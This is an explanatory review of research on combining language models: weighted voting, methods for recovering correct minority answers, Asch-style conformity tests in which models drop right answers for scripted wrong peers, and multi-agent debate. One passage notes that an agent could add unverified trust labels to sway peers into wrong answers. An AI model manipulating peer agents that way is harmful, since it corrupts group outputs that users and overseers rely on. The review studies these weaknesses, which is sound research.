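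Kohli tried similar methods, and they closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the vote and independent voting, even with access to the right answers. The two results are consistent because the groups differed. Kohli's models were all between 64 and 72 percent accurate on MNLI, so under the formula above the best model's vote counts only about a quarter more than the worst one's. Rozza and colleagues had a much more uneven group, in which several weak models could outvote a strong one. Weighting helps prevent that, but it does little when equally good models make the same mistake.

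Combining models can also help more when they give probabilities. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets. Two learned methods of combining the forecasts were more accurate than any single model, but the models were still less accurate than the markets.

### When the minority is right

A majority vote discards a right answer that only a minority gives. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, counted such cases among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The three models answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, first alone and then in two rounds of debate. They ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of those, or 25.5 percent.

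He and colleagues attribute these cases to correlated errors, but independent voters would produce many of them too. Suppose three independent voters each answer a two-option question correctly with probability p. The chance of a lone right vote is proportional to p(1 − p)², and the chance of a lone wrong vote to p²(1 − p), so when the vote splits, the lone voter is right with probability 1 − p. For voters who are 75 percent accurate, that is 25 percent of splits. On WinoGrande, a two-option benchmark, the lone model was right in only 14 percent of splits, which does not indicate shared mistakes.

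Two wrong voters are less likely to agree by chance when a question has more answer options. CommonsenseQA questions have five. If three voters were each right 55 percent of the time and made their mistakes independently, the lone voter would be right in about 17 percent of two-to-one splits between a right and a wrong answer. The observed figure was 47 percent. This is probably because the models tend to make the same mistakes, although the debate may also have drawn them towards the same wrong answer.

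Always siding with the minority would produce far too many wrong answers, so a method has to recognise which minorities to trust. Minority Sentinel records how the models behaved during the debate, including whether the lone model kept its position, whether it brought new arguments, and how often others endorsed its reasoning. GPT-4o also rates the arguments. A small classifier, trained on debates with known answers, then decides whether to overturn the vote.

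The classifier overturned 48 votes, 39 of them correctly. It recovered 22 percent of the cases where the minority was right and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. When asked to read the debates and choose a side, GPT-4o recovered 40 percent of these cases, but it also overturned 94 correct majorities and lowered accuracy. The classifier's gain may be somewhat overstated, because He and colleagues chose the threshold for overturning a vote separately for each benchmark, based on the same results they used to report the gain.

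*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, a method that examines the agents' reasoning. It splits each agent's solution into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, producing a tree that branches where the agents' reasoning diverges. At each fork, another model compares the next few steps and chooses the better-supported branch. Yang and colleagues train this model on pairs of right and wrong branches, arranged so that a branch's popularity doesn't predict whether it is right.

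| Result for AgentAuditor | GSM8K | AMC (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Right minorities recovered | 65% | 82% |
| Right majorities kept | 97% | 92% |

AgentAuditor scored about 3.2 points higher than majority voting on average across four benchmarks and four ways of organising the agents. The agents were small models with three to eight billion parameters. With the strongest of these models, the majority vote was already right about 93 percent of the time on GSM8K, and AgentAuditor improved on it by less than one point.

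These recovery rates are much higher than Minority Sentinel's 22 percent, but the benchmarks differ. Minority Sentinel also did well on mathematics, where it recovered 11 of the 16 correct minority answers on GSM8K, but only 3 of 54 on CommonsenseQA. Another model can check the steps of a calculation, but the argument for a wrong common-sense answer may be as plausible as the argument for the right one. Neither method can help when no agent has the right answer, which happened on nearly 16 percent of the questions in the three-model debates.

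### The surprisingly popular answer

Another way to identify a correct minority answer is to ask people what they expect others to answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. In one test, people said whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predicted how many others would say yes. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people assume it is Philadelphia because that is the state's largest city.

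The following numbers are invented. Suppose everyone understands that 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60 percent would if it were not. Before consulting their own memories, they consider it twice as likely as not that it is the capital. By Bayes' rule, someone whose memory suggests yes is then 75 percent sure of that answer and predicts

$$0.75 \times 90 + 0.25 \times 60 = 82.5$$

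percent yes votes. Someone whose memory suggests no is 67 percent sure that Philadelphia is not the capital and predicts 70 percent yes votes. Since Philadelphia is not the capital, 60 percent of the group votes yes, and the average prediction is

$$0.6 \times 82.5 + 0.4 \times 70 = 77.5.$$

| Answer | Predicted votes | Actual votes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 77.5% | 60% |
| No | 22.5% | 40% |

"No" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is right. A majority vote would have chosen yes, as would a rule that followed the more confident side. The method works because nobody is certain whether Philadelphia is the capital, so everyone predicts a yes vote between the 60 percent expected if it isn't and the 90 percent expected if it is. Since it isn't, these predictions are too high, and the method chooses no. If Philadelphia were the capital, the same predictions would be too low, and the method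 would choose yes. According to MIT, the method made 22.2 percent fewer errors in the researchers' tests than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence.

Ordinary classifiers don't predict one another's outputs, so Luo and Liu (2019), in *Machine Truth Serum*, trained an extra model for each of 15 classifiers to predict how many of the others would agree with it on a given input. They compared the predicted votes with the actual ones. On six datasets with two categories, this corrected a net 10 to 32 percent of the cases in which the classifiers were almost evenly divided. Overall accuracy rose less. On a breast cancer dataset, for example, it was 96.1 percent with this method and 95.1 percent with a weighted majority.

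Ai and colleagues adapted the rule to language models by using records of how often each pair of models gave the same answer on other questions. They found that this version does worse than a majority vote on average. An example with four models shows why. Two are always right, and two guess at random between two options. If both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. The right answer then has 2 votes, fewer than the 2⅓ expected given the reliable models' record of agreeing with each other, so the rule selects the wrong answer.

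Their *inverse* rule calculates the expected votes as though each model had given a different answer. In the example, this gives only 1⅔ expected votes for the right answer, and the rule chooses it. In effect, the rule gives more weight to models that usually agree with others. With four stronger models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 90.0 percent, against 89.3 percent for a majority vote. But on the questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option, it scored only 18.7 percent, against 17.2 percent for the vote.

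Prelec and colleagues' original rule uses predictions of how others will answer the particular question, which these records of agreement don't include. In the Philadelphia case, people who know the answer also know that others often get it wrong. An average over thousands of other questions doesn't show that this one is misleading. To use the rule as intended, a language model would have to predict which questions mislead other models, even when it shares their training data and perhaps their mistake.

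## Will a model give up a right answer when its peers agree on a wrong one?

A majority vote doesn't change any agent's answer, but an agent that reads its peers' answers first may change its own. In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people do this even on a task that almost nobody gets wrong alone. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how eight people in the experiment sat in a row and picked which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Seven of them were actors, and on some trials they all named the same wrong line before the real participant answered.

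When the actors in Asch's experiments gave a wrong answer, participants went along with it about a third of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) puts the average at 32 percent, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) puts it at 37 percent. The figures may differ because Asch ran the experiment more than once. Participants made errors on 2.8 percent of trials with one actor, 12.8 percent with two and 33.3 percent with three. Adding more actors after that made little difference. When one other person gave the right answer, the error rate fell from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent.

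### The test for models

Experimenters test language models in much the same way, comparing a model's answers before and after it is shown a list of peers' answers, such as "Participant 1: C". The peers are invented and their answers scripted, so the experimenter can decide how many peers there are and whether they are right. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced one of the first benchmarks of this kind, BenchForm, built from 3,299 reasoning questions. Soffer and colleagues argue that scripts are acceptable because a model receives its peers' answers as text, which looks the same whoever wrote it.

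A model makes a *harmful revision* when it gives up a right answer for a wrong one after seeing its peers' answers, and a *beneficial revision* when it does the reverse. An experiment has to count both. Suppose a model working alone is right on 70 of 100 questions, and so is a group of peers who always agree with one another. Suppose also that the peers disagree with the model on 40 questions, 20 where only the model is right and 20 where only the peers are. If the model yields on 30 percent of the first 20 and 60 percent of the second, it loses 6 right answers, gains 12 and finishes with 76. A model that never yielded would finish with only 70, though it would look better in an experiment that used only wrong peers.

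When the peers are as accurate as the model, cases where only the peers are right are as common as cases where only the model is right. Seeing the peers' answers then helps if the model is more likely to correct its answer in the first case than to give up its right answer in the second.

### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. When four peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models switched to it on 22.8 percent of the MMLU questions they had answered correctly alone. The rate was 54.8 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and 71.0 percent on SimpleQA, which asks factual questions without answer options. When the peers agreed on the right answer, models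 that had been wrong adopted it even more often.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, reached the opposite conclusion after testing four smaller models on seven sets of multiple-choice questions with six scripted peers. They compared unanimous peers with a mixed group, in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Harmful revision, from a right answer to a wrong one, rose from 15.6 percent with the mixed group to 62.9 percent when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer. Beneficial revision, from wrong to right, rose less when all six gave the right answer, from 32.7 to 51.5 percent.

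The mixed group, however, already favors the right answer, which has three votes in it while each wrong answer has at most one. Such a group helps models keep right answers and correct wrong ones, so measured against it, wrong peers can do more harm than right peers can do good. Two of the same researchers, Hu and Qu (2026), later used a better baseline in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. They asked six models simply to double-check their answers to the same pool of questions. The rate of harmful revision was 10.3 percent, and the rate of beneficial revision was 7.6 percent. Six numbered "persons" who agreed with one another raised both rates by 47 or 48 percentage points.

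| Experiment | Right answers lost when peers are wrong | Wrong answers corrected when peers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Nielbo, MMLU | 22.8% | 59.6% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, GPQA | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, SimpleQA | 71.0% | 94.3% |
| Qu and colleagues | 62.9% | 51.5% |
| Hu and Qu, numbered persons | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Hu and Qu, panel of experts | 79.4% | 78.4% |

Even without the mixed group, Qu and colleagues' models gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. This may be due more to the questions than to the peers, since questions a model gets wrong alone tend to be harder. Overall, the small models seem about as easy to sway towards right answers as towards wrong ones, while the larger models are easier to sway towards right answers. By the arithmetic above, a larger model would usually benefit from a unanimous group as accurate as itself.

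### When models give way

Hussain and Nielbo also varied what the wrong peers did. The table gives the share of right answers that the models gave up for the peers' answer.

| What the model sees | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one right peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Unanimous wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| The same, claiming to be certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
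| The same, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Some of the models' right answers were lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. The models' average accuracy on GPQA was 36.9 percent, which gives k = 0.16 and implies that 57 percent of the right answers were guesses. Because a model that drops a guess isn't giving up something it knew, Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at right answers that models had kept when faced with one wrong peer. When faced with four wrong peers, the models still gave up 14.7 percent of those answers on MMLU and 34.4 percent on GPQA.

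Models conformed most when they were least able to check the answer themselves. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, they conformed more in subjects where they were less accurate (a correlation of −0.92). On SimpleQA, they gave up 77.5 percent of right answers that were numbers and 59.8 percent of those that were people's names.

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, used pictures to control difficulty directly. The models chose which of two lines, colours or groups of dots matched a reference. According to Dolan, the models were always right when alone. With enough wrong peers, some chose the wrong option almost every time. The closer the two colours were, the more the models conformed, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for the main model, Qwen2.5 32B.

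Confidence in a right answer does not reliably stop a model from giving it up. Some of Bellina and colleagues' models conformed less when they favoured the right answer more strongly, but others conformed more. Hu and Qu found that repeating a wrong answer to a model made it abandon at least half of the right answers to which it had given a probability above 0.99. After switching from a right answer to a wrong one, the models gave the new answer an average probability of 0.92, so a program could not easily spot the mistake by looking for low confidence.

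Size matters mainly because larger models can answer more questions. Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Size strongly predicted how many questions a model could solve alone but did not reliably predict how often it conformed. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between conformity and the number of parameters a model uses for each token, but conformity did fall as accuracy rose.

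Most of these models are much weaker than the best available in late 2026. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times, which showed what words it would use. It then chose between two candidate words, first alone and then after up to ten "participants" had all picked the one it chose less often.

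When ten participants chose a word that the model sometimes used itself, the model chose it 49 percentage points more often. The increase was 30 points for a word the model had never used but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and zero for a word far from it in meaning. The effect grew with the number of participants up to about five, then levelled off. Since several words could fit each blank, the models were not necessarily giving up right answers. But if strong models follow peers only towards answers they already find plausible, absurd mistakes will rarely spread among them. Mistakes that similar models share are more dangerous, because each model is likely to find them plausible.

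### Peers or repeated text?

Hu and Qu also removed the peers from the prompt, replacing the answers from six numbered people with the line "The answer is B" repeated six times, with no speaker. Harmful revision was 66.5 percent, higher than with the numbered people. It fell to 15.2 percent when the lines named an option that did not exist, so the models were reacting to the answer and not merely to the extra text.

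A model may still take an unattributed line as information from whoever wrote the prompt, so this control does not exclude every possible source. But it does show that a high conformity rate is weak evidence that a model is sensitive to a group. In a separate experiment with two of the models, one unattributed line overturned 91.6 percent of right answers, while six named speakers overturned 62.7 percent. A model that counted independent votes would be swayed more often by the six speakers. In a working system, a single mistaken note in an agent's context might therefore influence it as much as a majority of its peers would.

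### Who the peers are

Descriptions of the peers can still change how often a model yields. In Hu and Qu's experiment, calling them a panel of expert professors raised the rate of harmful revision from 66.5 percent with no speaker to 79.4 percent. When the experimenters hid the answer options, this description added only about two percentage points. Bellina and colleagues' models conformed more to peers described as "scientists" and "judges" than to those described as "kids" and "chatbots".

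Qu and colleagues gave some peers titles such as "team leader". Models switched to the titled peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often when five peers had titles than when one did, and the rise was almost as large when that answer was wrong. But the increase cannot be due to the titles alone, because the untitled peers always gave the opposite answer, so going from one titled peer to five also turned a minority of one into a majority of five. In a cleaner comparison, where all the peers gave the same wrong answer, giving one of them a title made models switch from the right answer to the wrong one only two percentage points more often.

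Soffer and colleagues tested whether a model follows peers from its own group more readily. Seven peers gave the same wrong answer, and the prompt assigned the peers and the model to groups. Without group labels, the models conformed on 13.3 percent of the questions they could answer alone.

| Groups named in the prompt | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
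| Blue and green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Describing the peers as members of the model's own family raised conformity slightly, but the increase could be chance. Describing them as GPT models roughly halved conformity. A meaningless colour had an even larger effect, so the models were not just judging which peers were likely to be competent. People show the same pattern more strongly. In a 1990 version of Asch's experiment that Soffer and colleagues cite, conformity was 58 percent when the peers came from the participant's own group and 8 percent when they came from another.

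Conformity was also higher when the wrong peers were presented as trustworthy. It was 19.6 percent when they were labelled as safety-tested systems and 6.2 percent when they were labelled as lacking that status. The label was a few unverified words in the prompt, which any agent able to write to its peers could add.

### Does one ally help?

Studies conflict on whether models conform less when they have an ally, a peer that gives the right answer. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, one ally cut conformity from 22.8 to 15.3 percent on MMLU and from 71.0 to 54.9 percent on SimpleQA. Bellina and colleagues found a marked drop when a fifth of the peers were right, and almost no conformity when half were. But in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, one ally among seven peers made no difference on average (conformity was 13.3 percent without the ally and 14.1 percent with it), and five of the 12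 models conformed more. Soffer and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which an ally increased conformity in most models.

Model size and the share of right peers may explain part of the disagreement. All four of Soffer and colleagues' models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less with one ally. With two allies among the seven peers, their conformity fell from 7.1 to 4.3 percent. That is a reduction of about 40 percent, close to the one-third reduction Hussain and Nielbo found on MMLU in a smaller group. The smaller models mostly kept following the wrong answer until the right peers nearly outnumbered the wrong ones. All of these effects are much smaller than the one Asch found in people, where one ally removed more than four fifths of the errors.

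When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, an ally from the other group that gave the right answer raised conformity from 16.7 to 21.4 percent, averaged over the three kinds of group. Such an ally from the majority's group had no clear effect. A correction from another company's model could therefore backfire if the prompt labels that model as an outsider.

Studies also disagree on whether a dissenter has to be right to reduce conformity. Soffer and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhu and colleagues in which a peer with a different wrong answer reduced it. Hussain and Nielbo also tested this and found almost no benefit.

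### Inside a model that has yielded

A model that repeats the majority's answer might still be computing its own. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for signs of this inside four open-weight models. They used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To reach Madrid, a model has to work out Spain first. Three scripted peers then all answered Rome. The word "Spain" appeared nowhere in the conversation, so any trace of it had to come from the model's own processing.

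A language model works in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Ni and Zou read these numbers just before the model began its second answer, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. For layer ℓ, the lens gives every token a score:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of numbers at that layer, and $J_\ell$ is a matrix, computed from many ordinary texts, that estimates how changes at that layer affect the last one. "Norm" rescales the result, and $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer into token scores. A layer counted as a hit if "Spain" ranked among the top 100 of at least 128,000 tokens. Ni and Zou averaged the hits over a set of layers chosen in advance and subtracted the same average for an unrelated country, so zero means no more trace of Spain than of that country.

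They also ran a version in which the prompt hid the model's first answer.

| Model | Yielded, first answer visible | Trace of the original premise in those that yielded | Yielded, first answer hidden | Trace of the original premise in those that yielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
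| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

With the first answer hidden, all four models still represented the original premise while giving the majority's answer. Their representation of the premise could therefore come from the question alone, rather than from their earlier answer.

But a model could work out the premise and represent Spain internally without believing that Spain is the right country or using it in its answer. To test whether the premise could still affect the answer, Ni and Zou added the internal pattern for the original premise to the model's numbers. In the smaller Qwen model, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for an unrelated country. The difference was smaller in the larger Qwen model, and the change had no effect in Gemma and Llama. A weak trace of the original premise also doesn't prove that the peers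 persuaded the model. The trace nearly vanished in three of the four models when a coordinator simply ordered agents to give a particular answer, without anyone arguing for it. The experiment also covers only facts that a model knew at every step, which were 3 to 9 percent of the collection.

In the columns on yielding, Qwen3.5-4B gave in about eleven times as often when it could not see its first answer, while Llama gave in less often. A developer can therefore change how much a group conforms by choosing whether agents see their own earlier answers. Conformity rates are also hard to compare between studies that handle this differently. Qu and colleagues left the first answer in view, but Soffer and colleagues started a fresh conversation.

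### Why it is hard to resist only the wrong peers

Prompting a model to trust its own judgment can help it keep right answers, but can also make it less likely to correct wrong ones. Hussain and Nielbo tested six methods of this general kind on two measures. *Resistance* is the share of right answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and *receptivity* is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right. On MMLU, Reflection, which asks the model to reconsider, raised resistance by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo wrote another instruction to avoid this drop in receptivity, telling the model to change its answer only for a reason it could name. It raised resistance by 4.9 points but still lowered receptivity by 10.7.

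The five methods that required an immediate answer all lay close to a single downward-sloping line when plotted on the two measures. To see why, suppose a model has high, medium or low confidence in its first answer.

| Confidence in first answer | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 20% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 10% | 50% |

If the model keeps only its high-confidence answers when peers disagree, its resistance is 60 percent and its receptivity is 80 percent. If an instruction to stand firm makes it keep its medium-confidence answers too, resistance rises to 90 percent and receptivity falls to 50 percent. The instruction lowers the confidence the model needs to keep an answer, but it doesn't make confidence a better guide to which answers are right.

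At the rates measured on MMLU, Reflection raises accuracy only if the model is right and its peers wrong nearly twice as often as the reverse (15.3/7.9), so it would lower accuracy among equally accurate agents. A similar method gave a better trade-off in Qu and colleagues' smaller models, lowering harmful revision by 23 points and beneficial revision by 19.

A model needs new evidence about the question to improve in both resistance and receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo's sixth method had the model reason step by step before answering. In the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, resistance rose from 70.7 to 77.9 percent and receptivity from 62.9 to 72.5 percent. Neither changed much in subjects that depend on recall, and receptivity fell by 10 points on GPQA, where the models rarely reached the right answer. The researchers divided the subjects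 after noticing the pattern in their results, so the finding needs a test on new questions. However, someone who knew only the rule for dividing them classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

Step-by-step reasoning worked less well in Qu and colleagues' experiment, where it reduced harmful revision from 63.9 to 36.5 percent but also made beneficial revision less common. The models reasoned before seeing their peers' answers, and that reasoning stayed in the conversation. A model that had reasoned its way to a wrong answer could therefore use the same reasoning to justify keeping it.

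### Answers without reasons

Scripted peers usually give an answer without the explanation a real peer could offer. Qu and colleagues suggest that this makes models look harder to correct than they are. A wrong majority may only have to make a model doubt its right answer, but a model that could not solve a problem may need more than the letter of the right option.

There is little evidence on how explanations affect peers' influence. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, a one-line reason made wrong peers slightly more persuasive on MMLU and SimpleQA and made no difference on GPQA. They did not have right peers give reasons, so the result cannot show whether explanations help right answers more than wrong ones.

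In Ni and Zou's tests, peers sometimes gave a two-step argument. When they started from a false premise, saying that the Sagrada Familia was in Italy and that the capital of Italy was Rome, they were at least as persuasive as peers who gave only the answer. Gemma yielded to them 52 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the bare answer. When the peers named the right country but the wrong capital, Llama's rate fell from 90 to 8 percent and both Qwen models almost stopped yielding, although Gemma's rate barely changed. The models knew both facts, so they could have caught either error. The difference may be that peers who said "Spain" had also supplied the word that leads to Madrid. A wrong argument that contains a true step can therefore mislead a model less than a bare wrong answer, at least when the model can complete the argument correctly. The peers never had to defend their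 arguments in these tests, and the model could not point out their errors to them.

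## Does discussion move models toward the correct answer?

In *multi-agent debate*, real agents can defend and reconsider their answers, which scripted peers cannot do. Each agent first answers alone, then reads its peers' answers and reasoning before answering again. After a few rounds, a program takes a majority vote on the latest answers. If wrong answers are harder to defend than right ones, the agents should move towards the right answer.

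Du and colleagues proposed this procedure for language models in 2023. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) reports that their study and others of the time improved performance on school mathematics and factual questions. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) reports that ChatEval, an early system in which models with different roles discussed the quality of a text, had a 10 to 16 percent higher correlation with human ratings than a single model. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), pairs of models that exchanged one round of feedback did better than the same models working alone in 19 of 21 settings, by about 7 percent on average.

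The last two results compare a group with a single model. A majority vote taken without any discussion can often beat a single model, so we can only tell what the discussion added by comparing the group with that vote.

### Copying with no direction

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made that comparison and offered a theory of the result. In their model, an agent's belief is a tally with one number for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the tally. (Formally, the tally sets the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities.) After each round the agent adds one for every answer it has seen, including its own:

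$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{t-1} + c_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the tally after round t and $c_t$ counts the answers.

Suppose each of three agents starts with a tally of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 2/3. Every agent then adds all three answers to its tally. If all three are right (probability 8/27), each agent's belief in the right answer rises to 5/6. If two are right (12/27), every tally becomes 4 to 2 and the belief stays at 2/3. If one is right (6/27), the belief falls to 1/2, and if none is (1/27), it falls to 1/3. The average belief afterwards is still exactly 2/3.

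Choi and colleagues prove that belief is a *martingale*, meaning its expected value stays constant, whenever an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it sees. This condition holds when identical agents all see one another.

A constant average can hide large changes in individual runs. These changes are easiest to see if the agents keep no tally and each copies one of the last three answers at random. The table starts with two agents right and one wrong.

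| Round | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Average share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| 1 | 30% | 44% | 22% | 4% | 67% |
| 2 | 44% | 25% | 20% | 12% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 7% | 7% | 27% | 67% |
| Eventually | 67% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 67% |

With a growing tally, each new round changes the share less, so a run usually settles somewhere between 0% and 100% instead of reaching either. The average share is two thirds in both versions.

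When agents copy one another at random, discussion leaves the average share of correct answers unchanged, but it can make a majority vote less accurate. If two of three agents start out right, an immediate vote is correct. After one round of copying, the vote is correct 74 percent of the time, and eventually only 67 percent. If only one of the three starts out right, the group still ends up right a third of the time. But when most agents are usually right, copying turns more correct majorities wrong than it corrects, and the group ends up no more accurate than a single agent.

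### Debate against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. The table gives results for the version in which every agent sees every other.

| Model and task | Single agent | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds | Vote, no debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, average of seven | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of seven | 62.0% | 69.3% | 67.6% | 72.4% |
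| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 81.4% | 76.0% | 67.0% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 73.2% | 82.0% | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 79.4% |

Llama's arithmetic scores fall between those of a single agent and a vote, as we would expect if agents copied each other at random. Qwen's fall below the single agent's, which random copying can hardly explain. A vote was right on almost every problem, so random copying should have left the group at 81 percent or better. Something in the discussion must have drawn the Qwen agents towards wrong answers.

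Debate beat the vote in a few cases. On a professional medicine test of 272 questions, debate scored 80.5 percent and the vote 79.4, a gap of three questions. When the experimenters gave the agents roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2 percent and the vote 82.4, a gap of five questions.

Choi and colleagues also tested a version of debate in which agents kept their answer once it was right, which is impractical because it requires knowing the right answer. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9 percent, six points above voting without debate. So agents often reach the right answer during a debate and then abandon it. A practical version, in which agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority, scored about 76 percent after two rounds, which was better than ordinary debate but slightly worse than voting without debate.

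The theory leaves out arguments because its agents only count answers. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) tested how much arguments matter by having seven models from seven companies judge whether computer programs were correct. Shu then ran the programs to check the verdicts. After one round of discussion, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent, while accuracy changed by less than one point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3 percent switched to the majority's side.

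Shu then repeated the round with parts of the discussion removed.

| What the judges saw before answering again | Share of the rise in unanimity that it reproduced |
|---|---|
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 69% |
| Nothing from peers, only a request to look again | 80% |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasons | 92% |

The peers' reasons therefore raised unanimity by only about four percentage points. Most of the agreement appeared without any peers, so much of what looks like persuasion in a debate may come from asking twice. These figures come from the easier programs, because Shu had to drop every program on which some judge gave an unreadable reply, and most of those were programs the judges disagreed about.

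The agreement also made mistakes harder to spot. Before the discussion, at least one judge had dissented from about two thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts. After three rounds, every wrong verdict was unanimous. Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests. This changed 8 of 2,037 majority verdicts before the discussion, all for the better, and none after it, when nearly every panel was unanimous. Developers can therefore better identify a panel's doubtful verdicts by looking for disagreement before the judges see one another's answers.

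### What can tilt a discussion towards the truth

The average belief in the correct answer stays constant during discussion if every answer has the same influence. It rises if right answers have more influence than wrong ones.

Confidence scores can give agents with the right answer more influence. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent attaches a score from 0 to 10 to its answer, and its peers give higher-scored answers more weight. If two right agents report 8 and a wrong one reports 4, the right answer gets 80 percent of the weight, compared with 67 percent if all agents counted equally. If the right agents report 4 each and the wrong one 10, the right answer's share drops to 44 percent. The scores therefore help only if right answers tend to get higher ones, and language models often report high confidence in wrong answers. To address this,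 Zhu and colleagues trained their agents with one reward for scores that matched their accuracy and another for answering correctly after reading their peers' scores. They prove that debate with such scores moves towards the right answer on average.

An agent can also judge for itself what its peers wrote. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add this "private critique" to Choi and colleagues' tally as extra weight on each answer. If an agent's belief in the right answer is p, its expected belief after the next round is

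$$p + \frac{\delta}{S + C},$$

where S is the size of its tally, C is the weight that the round adds, and δ is the critique's advantage: the weight it puts on the right answer beyond the share p that the answer already had. Take the agent with a tally of 2 to 1. It reads three answers and adds a critique of weight 3, of which 80 percent, or 2.4, goes to the right answer. A critique that merely repeated its belief would have put 2 there, so δ is 0.4, and the belief rises by 0.4/9, from 66.7 to 71.1 percent. If δ stays the same, the next two rounds add only 2.7 and 1.9 points, because the tally keeps growing. Meanwhile the agents read the same text and grow more alike, so a vote among them gains less. Both effects would make a debate do most of its good early, and the second could make later rounds harmful.

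To improve the critique, Liu and colleagues train a model on its own disagreements. The model solves a mathematics problem several times, reads two of its solutions and answers again, and they reward it for correct answers at both stages. In their tests, this training improved debate among copies of each of three Qwen models. It also made each model better at solving problems alone, so better individual answers could also explain the gain in debate.

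Whether a critique has an advantage depends on whether the agents can check the reasons they read. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the results of such checks as additional votes. Suppose one agent is right, two share a wrong answer, and the model had no preference beforehand. The right answer then holds a third of the votes, so checking raises its probability if more than a third of the new evidence supports it. But the wrong answer leads by one agent's vote, so the right answer moves ahead only if the new evidence favours it by more than that.

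They also work out exactly when debate beats a vote. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the vote is right on 70, misses a right answer that some agent gave on 20, and has no right answer to choose on 10. A debate that recovers 40 percent of the missed answers gains 8. If it also finds a right answer to one of the last 10 questions and turns 5 percent of the 70 right answers wrong, it finishes 5.5 questions ahead of the vote. If it turns 13 percent of them wrong, the whole gain disappears. Debate can therefore add few right answers and spoil many where votes are nearly always right, as Qwen's are on arithmetic.

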